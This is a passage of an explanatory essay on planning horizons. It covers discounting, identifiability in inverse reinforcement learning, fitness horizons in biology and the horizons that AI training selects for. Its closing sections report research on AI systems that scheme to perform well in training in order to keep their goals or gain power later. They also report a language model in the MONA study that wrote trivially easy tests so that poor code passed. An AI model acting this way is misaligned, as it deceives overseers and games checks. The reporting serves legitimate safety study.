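An observer can tell the planner from the myopic agent by removing the treasure. If the planner knows the treasure is gone, it turns left, because a step right is worth at most 0.81 to it, for taking the snack two steps late. The myopic agent still earns 8.1 for its first step right, so it heads for the empty end of the corridor.

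This test assumes that the reward stays the same when the world changes. An observer who favoured the myopic explanation could reply that the agent earns 8.1 for stepping right when the treasure is there and 0.81 when it isn't, which makes the two agents match again. The observer can reply this way to any change, as long as the state includes whatever changed. But the myopic explanation then needs new entries in its table for every new situation, and someone has to do the planning to fill them in, whereas the other explanation needs only two prizes, a discount factor and a map.

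### Trading patience for a larger prize

An observer who is sure that an agent plans ahead may still be unable to tell how far. If the treasure is d steps away, the planner values it at 10 × 0.9^(d−1), which is more than the snack's 1 unit for any distance up to 22 steps. Suppose a second planner values the treasure at 100 and has γ = 0.81. Its value for the treasure is always the square of the first planner's, because 100 is 10² and 0.81 is 0.9². The square of a positive number exceeds 1 exactly when the number does, so both planners switch to the snack at 23 steps, although their effective horizons are 10 steps and about 5.

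The same holds for any choice between single prizes. Squaring both γ and the value of every prize leaves the order of preference unchanged, so we can't infer γ from any number of such choices.

Choices between bundles of rewards can distinguish the two planners. If there are two snacks on the left, which the agent would take on successive steps, they are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the first planner and 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 to the second. The first now goes for the treasure only if it is within 16 steps, and the second only if it is within 20. An agent that still goes right when the treasure is 18 steps away can't be the first planner.

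### Whether any trajectory is optimal for some goal

If an observer may choose any goal, the problem extends beyond γ. *Defining optimization* lists the objection, under "trivial optimization targets", that whatever a system does, one could argue it was optimizing for exactly that outcome. Under Yudkowsky's measure, an observer who ranks the actual final state above all others gives the system the highest possible score. In a continuous system, where each exact state has probability zero, the score would be infinite.

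Dovetail doesn't consider this a serious challenge and expects a good definition to clear it up. In a second *Draft*, on detecting optimization, Altair compares the problem to a puzzle about coins. A fair coin is as likely to produce 20 heads in a row as any other particular sequence of 20 tosses, yet 20 heads would convince most people that the coin wasn't fair.

Bayes' theorem explains why. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. If one coin in 10,000 always lands heads, then after such a run the coin is about 105 times as likely to be of that kind as to be fair. A fair coin is equally unlikely to produce any particular jumbled sequence, and a coin bound to produce that sequence would explain it perfectly. But if one coin in 10,000 has a predetermined sequence, and the million or so possible sequences are equally common among these coins, the coin is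 still about 10,000 times as likely to be fair.

Altair applies the same reasoning to final states. If a system ends up in a state that looks special, an optimizer is a better explanation than chance. If the state looks random, someone can still invent an optimizer that aimed for it, but that optimizer was so improbable beforehand that it remains unlikely given the evidence. Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state, to decide what counts as special. He adds that a system that stores its target inside itself must have a target with a fairly short description, because the system is only part of the state it is optimizing.

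A comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* similarly requires the goals an observer attributes to a system to be simple in some background language. This requirement also favours the planner over the myopic agent with its ever-growing table, at least once there are enough situations to make the table longer than a description of planning.

Altair's answer seems right about arbitrary targets, but his test for specialness has a problem. He told a commenter that he had in mind exact descriptions of deterministic systems. If such a system is isolated and its laws are reversible, anyone who knows its state and the elapsed time can run the laws backwards to recover the starting state. So the later state can't have a much shorter description than the starting state, unless the laws or the elapsed time need long descriptions. The test therefore works only on selected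 features, such as where the builders' bricks are, as with Flint's target set.

A similar objection applies to the choice of T. If an observer searches 1,024 dates for the one on which a system scores highest, there are up to 1,024 opportunities for a good score to occur by chance, so the observer should deduct up to 10 bits. An observer who fixed T in advance doesn't need to deduct anything.

Altair also suggests two tests that don't rely on the final state alone. The first checks whether the system pursues the same goal in other environments, such as the corridor without its treasure. The second looks inside the system for a stored criterion, sensors, and parts that act on what the sensors detect.

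### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Some researchers use it to train a machine to imitate an expert, others to find out what a person or animal wants. The table of long-run values would work as a reward for imitation as long as the treasure stayed in place, but it would be the wrong reward for understanding the agent even if the treasure never moved.

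Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that take every action with some probability but take better actions more often. Such agents reveal more than perfect optimizers do, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that any such behaviour fits any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For each γ, and for any values v(s) that the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces the behaviour:

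f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ × (the expected value of v(s′)) + v(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ sets how random the agent's choices are. Setting γ to 0 explains a far-sighted agent's behavior as if the agent were myopic, and setting γ close to 1 causes the opposite error.

Suppose an agent with λ = 1 goes right 90% of the time and left 10%. The formula, with natural logarithms, implies that going right is better by ln 9, or about 2.2 units in total. Going right might give an immediate reward that is 2.2 units larger. Or both directions might give the same immediate reward, but going right leads to a state worth 2.4 more if γ is 0.9, or 4.4 more if γ is 0.5.

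Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the behaviour gives only n(k−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. That leaves n numbers free even when γ is known. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic agent, because they treat an action's probability as depending only on its immediate reward.

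An observer who can't identify a reward function from one agent's behaviour can often recover it, up to an added constant, by watching a second agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or environment. The observer must know both discount factors, and the two agents' problems must differ enough for the equations to separate immediate from future rewards. If the problems barely differ enough, small errors in estimating the agents' behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

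Observing agents with a different γ isn't always enough to identify their reward. For example, agents might have to move one cell left or right at every step around a ring of six cells, coloured alternately red and blue. All routes from the same starting cell alternate between the colours in the same way, so a bonus for every visit to a red cell wouldn't change the agents' behaviour at any γ, and an observer couldn't detect it.

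Behaviour near a deadline can also help to identify the reward. In the original corridor, an agent with three steps left goes for the treasure, but with two steps left it can't reach the treasure, so it takes the snack. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change with time, the observer knows the deadline and the value of the final state, and the environment is varied enough, then behaviour at every step up to the deadline determines the reward up to a constant. For example, a deadline of at least d + 1 steps is long enough if actions are deterministic, the agent can stay where it starts, it can reach every state within d moves, and γ isn't 0. If the reward may change from step to step, it is ambiguous again.

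These results assume γ is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) covers experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. The researchers tried values of γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With all the experts in each test environment, only the true discount factors had a reward that reproduced every expert's behaviour. But with only two experts in a toy environment, every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted, and about 40% of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks. So behaviour can determine both the goal and the horizon, but two experts may be too few, and a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that either is right.

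### Assuming the wrong discount factor

An observer may assume the wrong value of γ. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a framework for analysing mistakes of this kind. An IRL method relies on a model of how an agent's reward produces its behaviour. They call the method robust to a mistake in that model if the reward it learns is still equivalent to the true one. Under one of their definitions, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all possible policies in the same order.

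They prove that two rewards meet this standard exactly when one can turn into the other through a combination of three changes. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to move reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. The third, known as potential shaping, gives each state a number Φ(s) and adds

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

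The Φ terms cancel only if the agent discounts by the γ in the formula. An agent with a different discount factor γ′ gets an extra reward of (γ − γ′) × Φ(s′) at each step, discounted as usual. Two rewards that are equivalent at 0.9 can therefore favour different behaviour at 0.99. An observer who infers a reward at one discount factor may mispredict an agent with another, even if the reward fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

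Suppose the treasure in the corridor is worth only 2 to a planner with γ = 0.9. Going right is then worth 1.62, so the planner still passes up the snack. An observer who knows the snack is worth 1 but assumes that γ is 0.5 will conclude that the treasure is worth more than 4. If someone then offers the planner a choice between the treasure and a snack worth 3, each one step away, the observer will predict that the planner takes the treasure, but it will take the snack.

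The observer may also be wrong about the form of discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the earlier identifiability work it reviews, including Cao and colleagues' paper, assumes exponential discounting. Some IRL methods do allow for hyperbolic discounting, with weights like the 1/(1+d) that led an agent to abandon its plan to wait for 3 units. An observer who assumed exponential weights might conclude that such an agent had changed its goal between day 0 and day 30.

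### What competence over many steps implies

IRL normally infers an unknown goal from behaviour in a known environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reverses this and studies what an observer can learn about an environment by choosing an agent's goals and watching its behaviour. The agents accept goals such as "reach this state, then that one". A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

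They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent would act on enough goals can estimate every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.1 at depth 101 and 0.01 at depth 10,001. For near-perfect agents, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model encoded in its behaviour if its failure rate stays below 1 at large enough depths.

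The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals it can't achieve together and note which it pursues. A gambler's bets would reveal similar information. If someone will bet on more than 69 heads in 100 tosses but not on more than 70, they probably think the coin lands heads about 70% of the time. More tosses would give a more precise estimate, much as deeper goals do.

Myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action, are different. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot usefully bound any transition probability from such an agent's behaviour, even if that behaviour is perfect. If every action had the same effects, for instance, any behaviour would be optimal, whatever those effects were. An agent can therefore be a perfect myopic optimizer without learning how likely any outcome is.

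A shallow goal can still take a long time to achieve. "Eventually reach the far side of the maze" has a depth of 1 even if it takes a million steps. The theorem for deeper goals gives no useful limit at depth 1, and the theorem for myopic agents covers only goals for the next step, so neither establishes what an agent must know to achieve one distant goal.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed around 4%. But the result shows only that the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only environments that the agent can observe completely.

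### The same number of bits at any horizon

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for just one known reward. They start from complete ignorance, with all possible transition probabilities equally likely. If there are n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly

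n × log2(m) bits

about the environment. (This n counts states, not the depth of a goal.)

The figure doesn't depend on the horizon. It is the same whether the reward is discounted at any γ between 0 and 1, totaled over a fixed number of steps, or averaged over the long run. There are m^n policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. The only exception is a reward that counts a single step, for which the figure holds only if every state has some chance of being the starting state. Otherwise, the policy's choices in states that are never the starting state wouldn't affect the reward.

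A one-step optimizer can therefore carry as many bits about its environment as an agent that plans for a million steps. This is compatible with the result from Richens and colleagues because the two results measure different things. Suppose a one-step optimizer gets a reward of 1 when a lamp is on, and it presses the left of two buttons. We can infer that the left button is at least as likely as the right to turn on the lamp, which rules out half of the possible environments and so provides one bit. But the left button's chance of turning it on could still be anything from 0 to 1.

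A single optimal policy also leaves much about the environment unknown, whatever its horizon. For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. Richens and colleagues get much more information because their agents respond to many different goals.

Harwood and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent adds up its rewards over time. If the observer is unsure which of two discount factors the agent uses, some of the bits may be about the discount factor, γ, instead of the environment. The loss is at most one bit, because one bit is enough to identify γ. An observer who doesn't know the reward either is much worse off, because for any environment with the same states and actions, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that can explain the same behaviour.

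### Scoring goal-directedness over time

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair asks when good performance implies that a system has the internal structure of an agent, including a model of the world and a way to plan. He proposes running every policy in a range of environments up to time T, discarding those that perform poorly or take too long to describe, and seeing how agent-like the rest are. He expects agents to outperform simpler rules as T grows, but hasn't yet stated this as a precise conjecture.

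The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, a table covering 10 steps needs about 2,000 rows, and one covering 30 steps needs about 2 billion. A long T therefore makes it harder for a table to pass as an agent. But a long T doesn't exclude every simple rule. A system can get through a maze of any length, as long as it has no loops, by keeping to the left-hand wall, so the environments also have to vary.

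One can also score goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's choices, but this requires an assumption about γ. Suppose the planner with γ = 0.9 faces the corridor 30 times, with the treasure one step away the first time and one step farther each time after that. It goes right the first 22 times and left the last eight. An observer who is correct about the prizes but assumes that γ is 0.5 will expect it to go left whenever the treasure is five or more steps away. That observer will predict only 12 of the 30 choices correctly, fewer than the 15 or so expected from tossing a coin.

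The observer could instead try many values of γ and keep the one that fits best. That would raise the planner's score to 30 out of 30, but the observer would get the same score by assuming a treasure worth 100 and a γ of 0.81.

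## Natural selection: fitness over one generation or many

Evolution by natural selection involves no foresight, so it has no planning horizon for an observer to infer. It is still a standard example of an optimizer without a mind, because it produces eyes and wings. Biologists compare competing types of organism by their fitness, roughly their capacity to survive and reproduce. Philosophers of biology have disagreed for decades about how many generations a measure of fitness should cover.

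### A type that grows on average but usually shrinks

Suppose two types of plant live in the same field. In each generation, the variable type multiplies by 3 if the season suits it and by 0.25 if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the season affects all plants of this type alike. The steady type multiplies by 1.1 every generation.

Over one generation, the variable type has the higher expected growth, (3 + 0.25)/2 = 1.625. After ten generations, its expected size is 1.625^10, or about 128 times its starting size, while the steady type has grown to 2.6 times its starting size. But in the median outcome, the variable type has five good seasons and five bad ones, and shrinks to (3 × 0.25)^5, or about 0.24 times its starting size.

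A few lucky runs account for the difference. Ten good seasons out of ten would multiply the type's population by 59,049. The chance of getting nine or ten good seasons is about 1%, but those runs contribute 82% of the expected population size.

The figure of 1.625 is an arithmetic mean, which adds the two growth factors and divides by two. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, which gives √(3 × 0.25), or about 0.87. This is the better guide to the typical outcome because growth multiplies. One good season and one bad one leave 0.75 of the plants, in whichever order they come, and over a long period about half the seasons are good. In logarithms,

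ln(size after T generations / starting size) / T → ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 0.25 ≈ −0.144

and e^−0.144 is 0.87 again.

The variable type has the larger expected size at every T, so a longer horizon doesn't reverse that ranking, but it does make the expected size a worse forecast. The probability that the variable type is ahead of the steady type is 50% after one generation, 38% after ten and 3% after 100. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) reports a milder case from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen. A population's size is multiplied by 1.1 in nine years out of ten, on average, and by 0.3 in the other. Its expected size rises by 2% a year, but the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors is about 0.97, so it is almost certain to die out.

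If each plant's luck were independent of the others', the arithmetic mean would be the right measure of fitness. A thousand plants of the variable type would then leave about 1,625 offspring, give or take 45, and the type would reliably outgrow its rival. Whether the plants share their luck depends on the plants and their field, and it matters more here than how far ahead the observer looks.

Ramsey, in the forthcoming *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, uses this distinction to challenge the common claim that variance lowers fitness. The usual example compares a type that always doubles with one that multiplies by 1 or 3. The second grows more slowly, although both have an arithmetic mean of 2. Ramsey considers this comparison unfair because growth is multiplicative when all members of a type do well or badly together. A fair comparison would use a type that multiplies by 1 or 4, which has a geometric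 mean of 2 and typically grows as fast as the type that always doubles. Ramsey agrees that the type that always doubles is fitter than the one that multiplies by 1 or 3, so part of the disagreement is about which mean to hold fixed.

### Numbers or shares

Evolutionary change is usually a change in a type's share of the population. Sober argues that fitness should therefore predict expected shares, which can change differently from expected numbers. If the two plant types start out equally common, the variable type's share after one generation is 73% in a good season and 19% in a bad one. Its expected share falls from 50% to 46%, even though its expected number grows faster than the other type's.

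The result for a single generation depends on the starting share. If the variable type starts at 1% of the field, its expected share rises to about 1.5%. Over enough generations, its share almost certainly falls towards zero, whichever of the two shares it starts from.

Ramsey objects to treating a type's share of the population as its fitness at all. If a jar holds 90 pennies and 10 dimes, and someone adds one of each every day, the dimes' share rises from 10% to about 17% in ten days. The dimes have no advantage in growth, and their share rises because they were rarer to begin with. For Ramsey, fitness concerns the number of descendants that organisms tend to produce, while changes in share also depend on the starting numbers.

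### When counting offspring isn't enough

In some cases, fitness cannot be measured over just one generation. Sober's main example is the sex ratio, which the biologist Ronald Fisher explained in 1930. If one mother has five sons and five daughters and another has ten daughters, counting offspring shows no difference between them.

Now suppose the next generation contains 100 males and 300 females, and each female has four children. Every child also has a father, so the males average 12 children each. The mother of ten daughters has 40 grandchildren, while the mother of five sons and five daughters has 80. If males outnumbered females by three to one, the mother of ten daughters would have more grandchildren, 40 to about 27. With equal numbers of each sex, both mothers would have 40. Selection therefore favours whichever sex is rarer, and this advantage appears only when grandchildren are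 counted.

Two generations aren't always enough either. Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, describe a "grandchildless" mutation in fruit flies, which leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes them all sterile. In other species, some mutations cause sterility only after dozens of generations. Sober accepts that there is no limit in principle on how far ahead fitness may have to be measured.

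One could keep the one-generation measure by giving less fertile offspring less weight. Pence and Ramsey reply that the weights would be fitness values, so later generations would still determine the result. Similarly, the myopic agent in the corridor matched the planner because its immediate rewards already contained the long-run values.

Counting in generations can also hide the advantage of reproducing sooner. Suppose two organisms each have two offspring and then die, as do all their descendants, but one line reproduces at age five and the other at age ten. After six generations, both lines have 64 members. After 60 years, the faster line has 4,096 members and the slower one 64. Pence and Ramsey conclude that fitness should be measured in time, over a period at least as long as the longest generation being compared. Measured over one year, both organisms would score zero because neither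 would have reproduced yet.

### Whether selection itself fixes the horizon

The one-generation measure became standard through the propensity interpretation of fitness, which Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty developed in the late 1970s. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that leave the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" explains nothing. The propensity interpretation avoids this problem by treating fitness as a tendency, like the fragility of a glass, which can explain why the glass breaks but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its early supporters measured this tendency by the expected number of offspring.

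Brandon later defended the short horizon as a fact about nature. In Sober's account, he objected to long-term measures because selection "proceeds through generational time" and "has no foresight". In effect, he argued that the evaluation horizon has to match the selection horizon. Sober replies that a long-term probability requires no more foresight than a short-term one. Pence and Ramsey compare a long-term measure to the half-life of uranium, which can describe decay over thousands of years even though no atom's decay depends on the future.

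Sober's reply seems right. Brandon's point constrains explanations of how selection works, but a process that acts one generation at a time can still have effects worth measuring over a thousand generations.

Brandon also complained that nobody can estimate the chance that an organism will have descendants in the distant future. Sober agrees, but points out that for the past, long-term outcomes are easier to determine than short-term ones. A family tree of species may show that one trait replaced another, but the number of offspring each type had in a given generation 60 million years ago is probably unknowable.

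### Measuring over millions of years

In the 1950s, the biologist J. M. Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years. According to Sober, Thoday chose such a long horizon because he wanted to define evolutionary progress. Pence and Ramsey object that the cutoff is arbitrary, since there is no good reason to count what happens a year before it and ignore what happens a year after. The measure also treats a type with one surviving descendant the same as a type with a billion.

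In 1984, Cooper proposed defining fitness as the expected time to extinction, which avoids having to choose a date at which to measure it. But under this definition, a line of ten plants that lasts 1,000 generations would be fitter than one that covers a continent and dies out after 900. Pence and Ramsey object that one can't recover the usual measures of fitness, such as growth rates, from the time to extinction.

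### Keeping both horizons

By 1989, Beatty and Susan Finsen (formerly Mills) were criticizing their own earlier measure. They asked why fitness should count only offspring and not later descendants, and whether an expected value was the right summary. One of their cases, which Sober adapts, has the same crossing curves as the two orchards. Type A produces more offspring than type B until some date, then fewer, and eventually none. Type A seems fitter in the short term and less fit in the long term.

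Sober sees no paradox here. Suppose one baby has a 99% chance of reaching age 20 and, if it does, an 80% chance of reaching 60. For another baby, the figures are 97% and 90%. The second baby is less likely to reach 20 but more likely to reach 60 (87% versus 79%). Long-term fitness likewise summarizes a series of short-term values, and an observer can use either.

The "two faces" in Sober's title are two uses of fitness. Fitness describes how an organism relates to its environment, and it is also a number used to predict how a population will change. Because of the second use, Sober lets the horizon vary with the problem, though cases like the sex ratio set a minimum.

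Pence and Ramsey say Marshall Abrams discusses at length the different time scales that definitions of fitness require. They also cite his argument that long-term probabilities follow from short-term ones, and so are mathematical properties of causes that act in the short term. On that view, the causes are found in nature, but the length of time over which to combine them can depend on what one wants to explain. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defines fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce "for a specified number of generations", much as Flint added "up to time T" to his definition of an optimizing system.

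### Letting the horizon go to infinity

Pence and Ramsey want a measure that applies to every evolving system, so they try to include all future influences on an organism's line of descent. Simply taking the expected number of descendants in the distant future doesn't work. If every line eventually dies out, every organism scores zero, and if some survive, the number may never settle. They use a long-run growth rate instead:

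F = exp(the limit, as t → ∞, of (1/t) × the expected value of ln N_t)

Here N_t is the number of descendants at time t. For lines that grow like the two plant types, F equals the geometric means, 0.87 and 1.1. Unlike an expected number of offspring, F reflects the sterility that the grandchildless mutation causes.

The limit exists only if the line always has some chance of surviving, which Pence and Ramsey admit is biologically unrealistic. One remedy they mention is to treat a line as extinct once it falls below some small size. The probabilities governing growth must also not change systematically over time, growth must not depend on how crowded the population is, and the population must not behave chaotically. They point to more general mathematics for populations that fail either of the last two conditions.

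Like the long-run average reward, F ignores any advantage that happens only once. If a well-fed bird raises ten chicks and its neighbour raises five, and both lines then grow at the same rate forever, the two birds have the same F. If there are no effects on later generations, Pence and Ramsey recover the ordinary one-generation measure by dropping the limit and setting t to one generation. That measure would distinguish the two birds, but it again requires choosing a horizon.

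They accept that choice for everyday work and agree with Sober that different problems call for different time scales. They defend the infinite limit only as an answer to the question of what fitness is in general.

### Environments that don't change back

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, argue that fitness can't provide a general long-term forecast, partly because environments can change permanently. Their example is based on peppered moths, whose dark and light forms each escape predators better on bark of their own colour.

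Suppose a new factory will either blacken a forest permanently or never open, with equal chance. Moths that match the bark multiply by 1.2 each generation, and the others by 0.9. Averaged over both possible forests, dark and light moths have the same geometric mean growth factor, about 1.04. But in any actual forest, one form grows by 20% a generation and the other shrinks by 10%, no matter how long the observer waits. This example limits where Pence and Ramsey's measure applies but doesn't refute it, because their conditions already exclude many permanent changes.

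If factories keep opening and closing, a long enough horizon covers both kinds of forest, and the average becomes informative. Doulcier and colleagues then raise a second difficulty, which is that mutation can turn the descendants of a dark moth light, and vice versa. If 1% of offspring switch colour in each generation, then ignoring selection, the difference in colour between the two lines shrinks by 2% per generation. About 13% of it remains after 100 generations and almost none after 500. In the long run, both lines grow at the same rate, so we can no longer use the measure to tell which colour was better.

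The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the environment to go through its usual changes but short enough for ancestry still to matter. Like the plateau between reaching a target and losing it, this range depends on two natural rates. Sometimes no horizon meets both conditions. If factories open or close only once in 1,000 generations, mutation will have erased most of the difference before the bark changes. Doulcier and colleagues recommend adaptive dynamics, a set of methods for modeling how organisms and their environments change together.

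### Agreement on more than one measure

Recent work has moved away from looking for a single correct measure. *What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?* (Sarkar 2024) reviews an exchange that began when Takacs and Bourrat criticized philosophers for treating the geometric mean as the definition of fitness. Takacs and Bourrat preferred the instantaneous growth rate, especially where generations overlap. Bengt Autzen and Samir Okasha agreed with the criticism but favoured a long-run growth rate for environments that fluctuate randomly. This rate is the continuous-time counterpart of the geometric mean, as Takacs and Bourrat (2024) recount in *Context Matters*.

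Sarkar thinks the two sides mostly agreed. Takacs and Bourrat had in mind populations that change deterministically, while Autzen and Okasha also considered those that fluctuate randomly. All of them accept that the right model depends on the scenario and the question. Sarkar suggests treating the two growth rates as alternatives to fitness because, as far as he can tell, the philosophical dispute has made no difference to how biologists work.

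He also reports some consensus among biologists that any proposed measure should be tested by whether it can determine if one type will replace another. For the plants in the field, the geometric mean passes this test and the expected number of offspring fails. The test would be less useful for the origin of a new body plan, which may appear without replacing an old one.

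## The time horizon that AI training rewards

Like natural selection, AI training favours whatever scores well over some period, called the selection horizon. Developers can set this period, at least roughly, whereas nobody set it for evolution. The period limits only which results training can respond to, so the trained system may steer towards outcomes that come much sooner or much later.

### Episodes and credit assignment

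In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers usually divide this experience into episodes, such as a game of chess or a conversation. Determining which actions earned a reward is called credit assignment. A common rule credits each action with its own reward plus all later rewards in the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

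Suppose an agent buys a ladder for 1 unit at step 1 and uses it to pick apples worth 10 at step 5. With γ = 1, buying the ladder earns a credit of 9, so training encourages it, whereas with γ = 0 it earns −1 and training discourages it. If the episode ends at step 4, the purchase earns −1 for any γ.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. To answer, he needs to know which outcomes training rewards, so he distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is the unit a designer would naturally name, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but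 it can't be longer, because no update to the model could have responded to anything after 1 July.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, an agent that always gives receives 990 units and one that always takes receives 100. But on any given day, taking earns that day's agent 1 more unit than giving. If training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if the designer calls each day an episode.

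Carlsmith points out that training a language model with the standard architecture rewards computation that helps to predict later tokens (words or parts of words) as well as the next one, so the episode is longer than a single prediction. Extra rounds of selection can also lengthen the episode. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last. Carlsmith thinks that this selection may exert much weaker pressure than the updates within each game.

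His definition excludes consequences that a supervisor only predicts. For example, a manager might reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profits over ten years. The updates depend on the manager's forecast, not on the actual profits, so the incentivized episode is still short. Yet the highest-scoring model might be one that aims at long-term profit.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

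Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins and score it after ten minutes. The model may earn the same reward whether its goal is to get coins in the next ten minutes or over all time. If so, the reward doesn't favor the shorter-term goal.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect training to produce either goals limited to the episode or goals that extend beyond it. Goals don't normally have a time limit, and a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of getting it solved after the five minutes are up. On the other hand, training penalizes a longer goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century would score badly. The unit of time a model would use is also unclear. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, that limit could correspond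 to a minute or a month of calendar time.

Carlsmith would tell the two coin-collecting goals apart by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode ends. A model with the ten-minute goal takes the coins now, while one with the longer goal waits. Developers can then train the model not to wait.

This test works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that knows this might take the coins now so that training doesn't change its goal, and plan to collect more later. Taking the coins would therefore be weak evidence of a short-term goal, especially in a model that knows a lot about its situation, while waiting would be good evidence of a long-term one.

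### Myopic learners that invest in the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that should consider only the present would learn to improve their own future inputs. In their main test, an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its last two choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
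|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should learn to defect. An algorithm fails the test if its agents cooperate more often than they defect.

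Agents trained with a simple algorithm almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At set intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the learners' settings, such as how fast they learn. Agents in large populations often failed, and shorter intervals led to more failures.

One explanation is that this outer round of selection rewards results over a longer period than the agents' own updates do. But agents sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every step and was based only on the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent's current and previous actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its latest reward is likely to be 0, while a habitual defector's is −0.5. Selection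 then keeps the cooperator without taking future rewards into account.

Two further experiments distinguished between these explanations. In the first, the outer round adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over the interval. They cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits the first explanation. The second used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, with γ = 0 and no outer round. If the agent's previous choices were evenly split, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent mostly repeats its last choice, which pulls the estimates towards −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

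Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will act myopically. The delay between investment and reward here was only one step, and each policy in the population experiments was a single adjustable number, so the agents weren't planning. The experiments are evidence about selection horizons, which depend on the whole training procedure.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what its readers liked and which readers came back. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, made predictions more accurate but changed the readers faster. The simulation assumes that recommendations influence readers, so it can't be used to estimate how strong the effect is on real sites.

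To fix this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from any investment. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with ten learners. It didn't work well on the simulated news site.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to prevent hacks that need several steps by shortening the selection horizon to one step. Training scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, and ignores the rewards for later actions. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, much as the myopic agent that matched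 a planner got its foresight from a table of long-run values.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using identical rewards, in three environments.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward if the tests were correct and a larger one if its code passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA-trained model, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten runs.

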